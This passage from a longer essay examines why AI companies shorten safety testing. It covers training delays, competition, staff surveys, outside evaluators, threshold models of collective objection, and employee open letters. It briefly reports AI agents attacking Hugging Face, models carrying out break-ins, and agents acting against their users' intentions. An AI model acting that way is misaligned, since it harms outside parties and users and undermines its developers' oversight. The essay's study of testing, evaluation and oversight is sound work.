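Besides asking for coordination, Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for its own research, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. OpenAI also decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Meta delayed Muse, so three competitors slowed down in one year without a binding agreement.

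No company in a one-off prisoner's dilemma would delay training, but the companies may have been protecting themselves. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, all disclosed between July and September. Those incidents may have made cutting tests riskier for the companies.

A company may also delay in the hope that others will follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which competition rewards good practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi objects that rivals copy the speed as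 well as the good practices.

It is hard to measure how much these delays hurt a company. Amodei called the six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day he announced the delay. That rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors always punish caution, but it doesn't prove that the delay did the company no harm, since investors were also reacting to whatever else they learned that day.

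The delay was also small compared with Anthropic's acceleration. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still make about 1.8 times the previous year's progress (2 × 46/52).

The delays are therefore good evidence that a leading company can tolerate a delay of some weeks, and fairly good evidence against the simplest prisoner's dilemma model. They don't show what a company would do if testing properly meant losing its lead.

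### Is competition an excuse?

Companies facing the same rivals have behaved differently, which suggests that competition doesn't determine what they do. Anthropic cited competitors in February when it dropped its commitment to pause, but in November it delayed a model without waiting for them. Although delaying one model is easier than making a standing promise, the company evidently had more room to act alone than it implied in February.

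A defender could reply that the pressure isn't the same for every company. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier. A company with a lead can give up some of it for safety, while one struggling to catch up may feel unable to slow down. A company far behind may also lose little by waiting if customers weren't going to choose its model anyway.

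It is more useful to judge the excuse of competition one shortcut at a time, by comparing what the skipped step would have required with what the company stood to lose. Giving Ana's team three more weeks would use up almost a quarter of a three-month lead, so competition could well explain why her company refuses. It is a much weaker explanation for publishing a system card weeks late or sending launch party invitations before the safety tests have begun. Monitoring the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have used some of OpenAI's computing power, but probably little time.

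AI companies would still have some reason to hurry without competitors, because they would prefer profits now to profits later. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the incentive to race into three parts: this preference (discounting), the risk that a company imposes on others, and the contest with rivals.

Repeating the excuse can also make it true. In the assurance game, a company that sees a 60 per cent chance of its rival testing fully should test fully too. If the rival's executives keep saying in public that competition leaves them no choice, the company's estimate might fall to 40 per cent. It should then cut its tests, which would give the rival's executives a real example of the competition they cite.

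## How to find out which mechanism is at work

A rushed test may be the result of competition, as an executive might say, but it could also happen because staff misjudge one another's views, keep quiet, have grown used to the practice or each see only part of it. The executive may not know which of these is the cause. Finding out requires learning what staff privately think and comparing it with the company's records.

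The survey methods in this section come from social science and from industries with longer accident records. The evidence on outside observers comes from AI companies.

### What each mechanism predicts

| Mechanism | Private views | Guesses about colleagues' views | Warnings on record | Written standard over time | Likely effect of publishing staff opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudged colleagues | Most disapprove | Far too little disapproval | Few | Unchanged | Large, because objectors learn that they are a majority |
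| Silence | Most disapprove | Roughly right | Few, or several early ones and then none | Unchanged | Small, unless speaking also becomes safer or more useful |
| Shifting standards | Disapproval shrinks with each launch | Roughly right, perhaps out of date | More at first than later | Loosens, or stays the same while exceptions multiply | May strengthen the practice |
| Divided responsibility | Few have a view of the whole | Few have thought about it | Scattered, each about one part | Unchanged | Small, because the missing facts are not opinions |
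| Competition | Most disapprove, including leaders | Roughly right | Many, with replies about rivals or dates | Loosens after rivals' launches | Small at one company alone |

These predictions follow from the theory, and nobody appears to have tested them together at an AI company. They also assume that one mechanism is acting alone, which is probably rare.

The first two rows are almost identical except for the guesses. Complaints and written rules therefore look much the same whether team members misjudge each other's opinions or are afraid to state their own, and a manager can only tell which it is by asking them.

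### A survey with two questions

Suppose that 200 people at Ana's company work on evaluation and release. An anonymous survey asks each of them:

1. Do you think one week of testing is enough?
2. What percentage of the people taking this survey do you think will answer no?

Of the 200 staff, 140 answer no, so 70 per cent disapprove. On average, staff guess that only 35 per cent do, which suggests that they badly underestimate how many of their colleagues share their doubts.

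Some of that gap could come from people who have no idea what their colleagues think, because they often answer 50 per cent. If all 200 did so, the gap would be 20 points even though nobody had misread anyone. The average here is well below 50, so these answers can't explain the whole gap.

The average can also mislead, because it would still be 35 per cent if 100 people guessed 65 and the other 100 guessed 5. If everyone in the first group objected to the one-week plan, 100 of the 140 objectors would know they were in a majority, and misjudgement would explain little of their silence. It is better to count the objectors who put the figure below half. If most of them do, the company has pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense.

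A few more questions help with the other rows of the table. Objectors who guess correctly but expect trouble or no response if they complain fit the silence row. The company can get some evidence on competition by asking staff whether they would still accept one week of testing if every rival tested for four. To detect shifting standards, it would need to repeat the survey after each launch, because people don't reliably remember what they used to think. Divided responsibility calls for a factual question, such as how many tests the company ran. If staff believe it ran 40 and it ran 28, they are judging a test plan that wasn't followed.

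### Hiding each answer behind a coin

Some questions are too risky for people to answer honestly even in an anonymous survey, such as whether they have ever signed off a test they knew to be incomplete. In 1965, Stanley Warner proposed a method for asking such questions, called randomised response. In a later, simpler version, each person privately tosses a coin. On heads they answer "yes" regardless, and on tails they answer truthfully, so nobody who sees a "yes" can tell whether it is true.

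The company can still estimate the total. If *π* is the true share and *λ* is the share who answer "yes", then half the staff say "yes" because of the coin and a share *π* of the other half say it because it is true:

*λ* = 1/2 + *π*/2, so *π* = 2*λ* − 1.

If 120 of the 200 answer "yes", *λ* is 0.6 and the estimate is 20 per cent. The margin of error is

1.96 × 2 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.14,

or about 14 points either way. The true figure could plausibly be 6 per cent or 34 per cent. An honest answer to a direct question from just 33 people would be about as precise, so the company is paying for privacy with five-sixths of its sample. (This treats the 200 as a sample from a larger workforce. If they are everyone the company wants to know about, only the coins are random and the margin is about 12 points.)

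The protection isn't complete either. When an employee answers "yes", the probability that she has signed off an incomplete test rises from one in five to one in three. That could make a suspicious manager wonder about her, but it isn't enough to justify an accusation.

The method depends on people following an instruction that many find uncomfortable. An employee who has never signed off a bad test has to say "yes" if the coin lands on heads, and she may refuse because it feels like a confession. Suppose that 100 of the 200 toss heads and 20 of them say "no" instead. Then 80 people say "yes" because of the coin and 20 because it is true. The total is 100, which is the number expected from the coin alone, so the estimate falls from 20 per cent to zero. Leslie John and colleagues found in experiments published in 2018 that such refusals can make randomised response less accurate than asking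 directly.

### Small teams, distrust and strategic answers

Randomised response is nearly useless for the team of ten. If two of them had signed off an incomplete test, about one survey in seven would produce a negative estimate of the number who had done so.

The ordinary two-question survey has a different problem in small teams, where published results can reveal individual answers. If the company reports that eight of ten disapprove, each of the two who approve learns that all but one of their colleagues disapprove. If the two identify each other, they know exactly who the eight are. Companies often report results only for larger groups to prevent this. That protects people, but it can hide the team that matters, since a testing team in which nearly everyone objects will barely change the average for a department of 200.

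Staff also need to trust whoever holds the answers. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes a post by Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired, saying that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. He is hardly a neutral witness, but if even some employees feel that way, a survey emailed by the company will miss them. Suppose that half the 140 objectors at Ana's company don't trust the survey and ignore it, while all 60 supporters reply. The survey would show 54 per cent disapproval instead of 70. An outside body that collects the answers and gives the company only totals would probably do better.

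People may also misreport their views to get the result they want. A tester who wants longer tests could exaggerate her doubts, and a product manager could hide his. In 2004 the psychologist Drazen Prelec devised a scoring system that uses the same two questions to discourage this. It rewards people whose answer is more common than the group predicted. In the example, 70 per cent disapproved when people had predicted about 35, so those who said they disapproved would score well.

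Prelec's system gives people a reason to be honest only if they treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. Ana doesn't do this, which is why she misjudged her colleagues. So the system may work worst where pluralistic ignorance is strongest. Paying people according to their answers also requires keeping track of who gave which answer.

### What safety-culture surveys have achieved elsewhere

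Nuclear plants, airlines and oil companies have surveyed staff about safety for decades. These surveys typically ask people whether they agree with statements such as "managers here put safety before production". These statements are about the organisation, so they resemble the second question above, and the surveys have no equivalent of the first. If everyone at a plant privately rejected a practice but wrongly thought their colleagues accepted it, they would all report a poor culture, and the results would not show that nobody supported the practice.

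The best evidence from nuclear power is a 2014 study by Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes, which compared a survey of nearly 2,900 workers at 63 American sites with the sites' safety performance. Sites with better survey scores tended to perform better in the same year. The link with the following year's performance was weaker, and the researchers were cautious about it.

One reason for caution about safety surveys is that accidents change how people answer them. Jeremy Beus and colleagues combined the results of many studies in 2010 and found that past injuries predicted an organisation's survey scores better than the scores predicted later injuries. Such studies also mostly cover common injuries, such as falls and cuts. An AI company would be using a survey to look for the risk of catastrophe, but catastrophes are too rare for anyone to test whether survey scores predict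 them.

A good score on a safety-culture survey can be badly wrong. Stian Antonsen studied Snorre A, a Norwegian oil platform where a gas blowout in 2004 could have killed everyone on board. Workers had given fairly favourable answers in a safety-culture survey the year before. Investigators who interviewed people and read documents after the blowout described a much worse organisation. Hindsight may have made them harsher, but they also had evidence that a questionnaire doesn't collect.

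At Boeing, by contrast, a survey did find the problem. In November 2016 the company surveyed the employees who did certification work on behalf of the American aviation regulator. A congressional investigation of the 737 MAX later disclosed that 39 per cent of those who replied had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The first MAX crash happened nearly two years after the survey. Nobody knows whether acting on the results would have prevented it, but Boeing had a clear sign of organisational silence in time to investigate.

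NASA commissioned a survey and interviews after losing the shuttle Columbia in 2003. The consultants concluded that staff were strongly committed to safety in principle but did not feel fully comfortable raising concerns with management. This helps explain why warnings were scarce, but because the survey came after the accident, we don't know whether the same survey in 2002 would have revealed the problem.

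A bad result is therefore worth investigating, but a good one is only slightly reassuring. An AI company would also learn more by asking about a specific practice, such as a one-week test planned for next month, than by asking about its culture in general.

### What the company's own records can show

Records have the advantage that people usually made them before anyone thought of asking which mechanism was at work. Four kinds are particularly informative.

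For each alert, a company can note when someone first noticed the problem, when a person with the authority to stop the work heard about it, and when the work stopped. A long delay before that person heard suggests that information is getting lost between departments, while a long delay afterwards suggests that somebody knowingly let the work continue, which fits shifting standards or competition better.

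The measured delay depends heavily on the starting date. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* counted at least a week between the agents' first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its own models had carried out the attack. By the dates OpenAI published later, at least 55 days passed between agents first reaching the internet and that realisation. One case proves little, whichever date is used. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) documented 44 incidents in which AI agents at major developers acted against their users' intentions, and timing how staff responded to each would reveal far more.

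A waiver is formal permission to skip a rule. If managers grant two for one launch, five for the next and nine for the one after, without new evidence that the skipped steps were unnecessary, standards are probably slipping. If all nine were granted in the week a rival announced a model, competition is the better explanation. Barkett and colleagues' test of framework revisions makes a similar comparison with published rules. A company that grants no waivers may be strict, or it may have relaxed the rule so far that nobody needs one.

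Comparing the tests planned with the tests run can expose divided responsibility. Suppose a plan lists 40 tests and staff run 28. If ten people each dropped one or two without knowing about the others, nobody decided to drop all 12. If one manager crossed out all 12, investigators should ask why the others went along with it. The company should also keep the plans from earlier launches, because a team that used to plan 40 tests and now plans only 28 can run every test on its current plan.

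Written objections show how far a concern got. For each one, an investigator would want to know who received it, whether they replied, what reason they gave and what changed. OpenAI executives reportedly answered a warning about monitoring by citing the release schedule, and such a reply is better evidence of deadline pressure than a survey would be.

Records also become less reliable once people know that others will read them. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI and has described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro. Lawsuits like this can expose old messages, but they also give employees a reason to raise later concerns by phone instead of in writing.

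### Grades from a distance

Outsiders can check some of this. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade developers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+.

The experts work from public documents and the companies' own answers to a questionnaire. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), for example, OpenAI stated that outside testers had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. This answer establishes that outside testing took place, but the testers are the ones to ask whether they had enough time. METR, one of the testers, had said publicly that its time with o3 was relatively short.

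An index of this kind helps readers compare companies' written standards and track them across editions. It provides little evidence for the other columns of the diagnostic table. Any of the five mechanisms could be at work in a company graded C+, and a better whistleblowing policy would raise the grade even if staff were afraid to use it.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gave outsiders much more access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of that access in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

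OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days at the end of July, then twice more in August, for a total of six days. The return visits helped considerably. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected, and ended with about 1,300. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

The two sides agreed on seven questions about the models: which ones took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid anything, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself encouraged them. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation was out of scope. The period formally began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators spoke to nine researchers in some depth about the agents and the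 data, but not about why staff let the evaluations continue.

They also could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI told them it had closed the model to its own researchers as well.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators stated that they had noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. METR depends on good relations with developers, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They wrote that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions.

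Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, called the result "not exactly a complete study" in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), partly because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. Greenblatt himself had complained that the agents' analysis was often wrong or overconfident. The criticism is fair, but the investigators had made most of it themselves, and three people could not have read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days.

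### What became of the embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit evaluators with access like an employee's. Such access could help identify which mechanism is at work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that many risks depend on the procedures and norms around a model, including how a company responds to worrying behaviour, and that an outsider who receives only a finished model to test sees none of these.

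Negotiations over the details were difficult. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

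Anthropic eventually gave METR fairly generous terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. The METR staff have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

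Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

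OpenAI announced its programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms below come from statements by the evaluators and OpenAI, many of which Zvi quotes, and from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
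| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, over four months | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or its own proof to publish what employees tell it |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour, over six weeks | May not publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Models' inner workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

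Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant each request for more information, although Transluce will publish a list of its requests and which ones OpenAI refused. The full findings will also go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with some authority over the company will see a version that management has not edited.

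It is too early to judge the results, since Transluce's team doesn't start until early December. But the programme's design limits what it can reveal about shortcuts because, as Zvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Evaluators could find every fault in a model without learning whether a tester had reported any of them or what her manager said. The closest planned check is a second Transluce assessment in early 2027, which should include information on how test results affect release decisions.

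Interviews with staff would add most, and METR has proposed that developers allow private ones. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders by telling them "what you're missing". The results depend heavily on who picks the interviewees. If evaluators chose three of the 200 staff at Ana's company at random, and people spoke freely, the evaluators would have a 97 per cent chance of hearing from at least one of the 140 objectors. The company could pick all three from the other 60.

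## Making private disagreement known

Suppose everyone at Ana's company learns from the survey that 140 of the 200 staff think one week of testing is too short. If the one-week plan has lasted only because the objectors thought they were outnumbered, or because nobody wanted to object alone, the company could drop it within days. If the plan has lasted for some other reason, announcing the result may change very little.

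The theory behind this comes from sociology and economics, and the experiments took place in laboratories, online and in Saudi Arabia. The evidence from AI companies is mainly two collective statements by employees, and it is hard to say what would have happened without them.

### Ten people and their thresholds

Every objector on Ana's team had a threshold of five others, but people's thresholds can differ. Granovetter (1978) modelled what happens when they do in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. His main example was riots, but the model covers any yes-or-no decision that gets safer or more attractive as more people make it, such as joining a strike or walking out of a boring lecture.

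Suppose ten evaluators each have a different threshold, from 0 to 9. The evaluator with a threshold of 0 objects to the one-week plan without any support. Her objection is enough for the colleague with a threshold of 1 to object, their two objections are enough for the colleague with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten have objected.

If the threshold of 1 were 2 instead, the first evaluator would still object, but she would be the only one, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two objections.

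| Thresholds | Average | How many object |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

The last row adapts an extreme case from *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020). Everybody on that team is keen to object and needs only one ally, but nobody will go first. Objections spread to the whole team only if, at every stage, more than *L* people have thresholds of *L* or less, where *L* is the number who have objected so far. The team in the second row fails this condition when *L* is 1.

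Average opinion therefore predicts very little about how many people will act. In a larger example, Granovetter gave 100 people normally distributed thresholds with an average of 25. He kept the average fixed and increased the spread. The number who acted rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation reached roughly 12.2.

Whether objections spread through a team also depends on chance. Suppose a company formed teams of ten at random from staff whose thresholds (the number of colleagues who must object before they will) were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. About 35 per cent of teams would have nobody with a threshold of 0, and another 13 per cent would have one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. Nearly half the teams would therefore produce at most one objector, and a manager could easily mistake the difference between these teams and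 the others for a difference in what they believe.

Friendship can also change the outcome. Granovetter imagined someone who will act only once half of a crowd of 100 has. If 48 have acted, he waits. But if 20 of the 100 are his friends, 15 of those friends are among the 48, and each friend counts double, then it feels to him as if 63 of 120 have acted, and he joins in.

Granovetter did not test his model on real events, and the model assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko ran simulations in which people sometimes acted too early or failed to act. A little randomness made the outcome more predictable and could restart a stalled cascade. In the second team above, suppose each of the two people with a threshold of 2 has a 10 per cent chance of objecting anyway at any given meeting. The chance that at least one does so within five meetings is 1 − 0.9^10, or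 65 per cent, and everyone else then follows. This assumes the original objector is still objecting at the fifth meeting, but someone whom colleagues have ignored four times may well have given up.

### Preferences that people hide

In *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989), the economist Timur Kuran used a similar model to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. He argued that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. He called this preference falsification, which means misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. A government that looks unshakeable can then lose its support after the opposition appears to grow slightly.

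When many members of a group falsify their preferences, the result can be pluralistic ignorance.

Kuran's account helps explain how thresholds can fall without anyone noticing. Suppose one of the evaluators with a threshold of 2 reads about the attack on Hugging Face and becomes worried enough to object with only one ally. All ten evaluators then object at the next meeting. Their manager will probably look for a large cause, such as an organiser or a scandal, even though the only initial change was a small drop in one evaluator's threshold.

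He later applied the theory to the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe, which surprised both the participants and the governments they overthrew. The theory explains this surprise well but is much less useful for forecasting, because the preferences that matter are hidden. It is also easy to apply too freely in hindsight. Once objecting is popular, people who sincerely liked the one-week plan have a reason to claim they always had doubts, so complaints made after a practice collapses will tend to exaggerate how unpopular it was.

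### When everyone knows that everyone knows

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. It is not enough for each person to learn the fact separately.

In the original team of ten, eight people object, and each will speak only if they expect at least five others to. An outside surveyor emails each of them privately to say that eight of the ten object. Ana now knows that she has seven allies, but she doesn't know who else has read the email. If she gives each of the seven a 60 per cent chance of having read it and being ready to speak, the chance that at least five will speak is only 42 per cent, and her colleagues have the same doubt about her.

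If the manager reads the result aloud to the whole team, that doubt disappears, because Ana and the others can see one another hearing it.

Even this may not be enough, because all eight could still wait for somebody else to begin. As in the assurance game, everyone staying silent and everyone speaking are both stable outcomes. A conditional pledge can avoid this. The objectors sign a letter that an organiser will publish only if at least six people sign, so nobody can end up alone. They must trust the organiser to keep the letter secret if too few people sign.

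### Experiments on changing norms

In 2020, Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott published an experiment that is the closest test of what a survey result can do. They brought together 500 young married men in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30, and asked them privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. About 87 per cent said yes, but about three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their session agreed.

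The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure. Afterwards, every man chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had learned the figure, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of the others. Three to five months later, 16 per cent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other men's wives. The difference in how many wives had such a job was small and not statistically significant.

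This is strong evidence that correcting a mistaken belief can change behaviour outside a laboratory. The later figures are weaker evidence than the sign-ups, because the husbands reported them and some didn't take part in the follow-up. A man could sign his wife up without waiting for anyone else, so only he needed to learn the figure. Ana, by contrast, needs five colleagues to act with her, and their employer may object.

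In 2018, Damon Centola and three co-authors studied another route to change, in which a determined minority wins over the rest of a group. They put 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, the members of a pair saw a photograph of a face and suggested a name for it, earning money if their suggestions matched. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people who always suggested a different one. Minorities that reached about a quarter of the group won over most of the others, while smaller ones failed.

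There is little reason to expect the same threshold of a quarter, or three people, on Ana's team. Nobody in the experiment was attached to the old name or had the authority to impose it, and a dissenter lost only a few small payments. The experiment is better evidence that a minority can change a group's convention than of how large the minority has to be.

James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler (2021) studied both successful and failed changes of norms. Their laboratory groups began with a norm that suited most members. The researchers gradually changed what members stood to gain until most would have been better off with a new norm, but anyone who departed from what others were doing paid a penalty. In 96 per cent of cases, a threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the old norm.

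When the participants could set the penalty themselves, they set it too high, and harmful norms often survived. But most groups abandoned the harmful norm when the researchers helped them reach a common understanding of the benefits of change. The people who started the change tended to be more comfortable with risk and to dislike conformity more.

Andreoni and his colleagues knew everyone's preferences because they had set the payoffs, so no one could predict events at an AI company that accurately. The finding about penalties probably applies more widely. A team whose members mock anyone who asks for more testing has also set its own penalty, and its members could lower it without asking management.

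### Thirteen signatures in 2024

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They asked the companies to commit to four things:

1. not to enforce agreements that ban criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity;
2. to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
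3. to support a culture of open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets;
4. not to retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other routes have failed.

Eleven of the 13 signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI. Six signed anonymously, and some of the group said they feared retaliation. Of the five who still worked at one of the companies, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name. This suggests that signatories withheld their names more because they feared reprisal than because they were unsure what colleagues thought, though 13 people are too small a sample to show much about other staff.

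Particular changes are hard to trace to the letter. According to The Decoder, OpenAI pointed to its anonymous hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee, but the hotline and OpenAI's first steps towards dropping its ban on criticism both predated the letter. The companies have since done more of what the signatories wanted, such as publishing their policies on raising concerns, but journalists, campaigners and a senator were also pressing them to do so.

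### "Pacing the Frontier"

The second statement, "Pacing the Frontier", had far more support. Employees of several AI companies published it on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They said that each company and country was under strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

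akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), saved that day, lists 1,134 signatories, of whom 867 gave their names. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Among them were Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 a few days later.

In the simplest threshold model, publishing more than 1,100 signatures should have brought in everyone who was waiting for a few hundred others to sign, but fewer than 200 more people signed in the first days. Perhaps most people willing to sign already had, or perhaps many who saw the list were indifferent, busy or opposed.

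Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes Andrew Trask's estimates, based on LinkedIn's staff counts, that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter by the first evening. These shares don't measure how many employees agreed with the letter, because those who didn't sign may not have rejected it.

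John Schulman, now at Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Jeff Klingner of Google, who also signed, hoped that coordination would become possible once people at all the companies in the United States and China saw that the others also wanted to slow down.

But the signatures made it common knowledge only that many employees want the option of slowing down, not that they want to use it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories did not call for a stop or a pause. Among those who signed, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, while David Clyde of OpenAI said he was afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown soon.

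The soft wording was probably deliberate. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, complained that the statement played down the danger and should have mentioned an option "to stop". Zvi preferred that wording too, but thought many people would not have signed a statement that included the word "stop".

In an earlier online discussion, a commenter who worked at an AI company said they would be shocked if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, publicly asked for every AI company to be shut down, including their own. That guess may still be right despite the 1,134 signatures, because someone can want tools for a future slowdown and oppose stopping now. To test it, an organiser would have to offer the same people both the existing statement and a call for a shutdown.

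OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement within about a day, but later events are harder to attribute to it. Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack had already shaken him and led OpenAI to pause training. In September, Amodei called for limits on the pace of progress, but he had signed the statement himself, so his employees may not have needed to persuade him. The attack also gave the US government a reason to pay attention apart from the statement.

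The statement did not ask any company to restore a particular test, so it is weak evidence on whether disclosure can end a shortcut. One of Zvi's readers argued that letters work when employees use them to put pressure on their own management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded that the board bring back Altman. In another letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees did urge their own companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen restrictions on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. So employees of rival companies can evidently organise in large numbers, and they could presumably do so over a minimum testing period, but that would mean criticising their own managers' decision.

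### When disclosure fails

Revealing what staff think corrects mistaken beliefs about their colleagues' opinions, so it can't do much when those beliefs are already accurate. If 104 of the 200 staff at Ana's company object and people had guessed about half, they learn nothing new about the split from the announcement. Each side does learn that it can't expect the other to give way, and the current plan has the advantage of already being in place.

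Disclosure may also fail if the company is willing to punish people who speak. Suppose the eight objectors on Ana's team would certainly get their four weeks back by objecting together. Ana values getting the weeks back at 12 points, and she would lose 5 points in time and goodwill by objecting. If she expects the company to dismiss one of the eight at random, and she values her job at 100 points, she faces a further expected loss of 12.5 points and keeps quiet. With 40 objectors, the same threat would carry an expected loss of only 2.5 points, so she would speak. A larger group protects its members if the employer can punish only a few of them, but not if it can take back everyone's shares.

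Only one of the current employees who signed *A Right to Warn* gave his name, while about three-quarters of the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" did. This may be partly because someone who signs next to their company's chief scientist runs little risk. The difference could also be due to the wording or to two more years of worrying news, and it doesn't show that staff had become freer to criticise their employers.

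If competition causes the unsafe practices, a survey inside one company doesn't change what its rivals will do. Hadfield wrote that he had seen the pace of AI put pressure on companies "to cut corners on safety", and that they couldn't currently coordinate. Joint disclosure by staff at several companies could help in an assurance game, where each company prefers to be safe if the others are, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by cutting corners whatever the others do.

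### What if most people support the shortcut?

A survey could find that 120 of the 200 staff are happy with one week, when the staff had guessed that only 90 were. Supporters who had been slightly embarrassed about the plan would learn they are in the majority, and the manager could cite the result whenever somebody asked for more time. The 80 objectors would have less reason to speak up.

Publishing what people do also risks spreading the behaviour. In 2007, Wesley Schultz and colleagues reported an experiment in which they told Californian households how much electricity their neighbours used. Households that had been using less than average increased their consumption, although a smiling face printed next to the figure prevented this. If an AI company announces that most of its teams skip a certain test, even as a criticism, it may encourage the other teams to skip it too.

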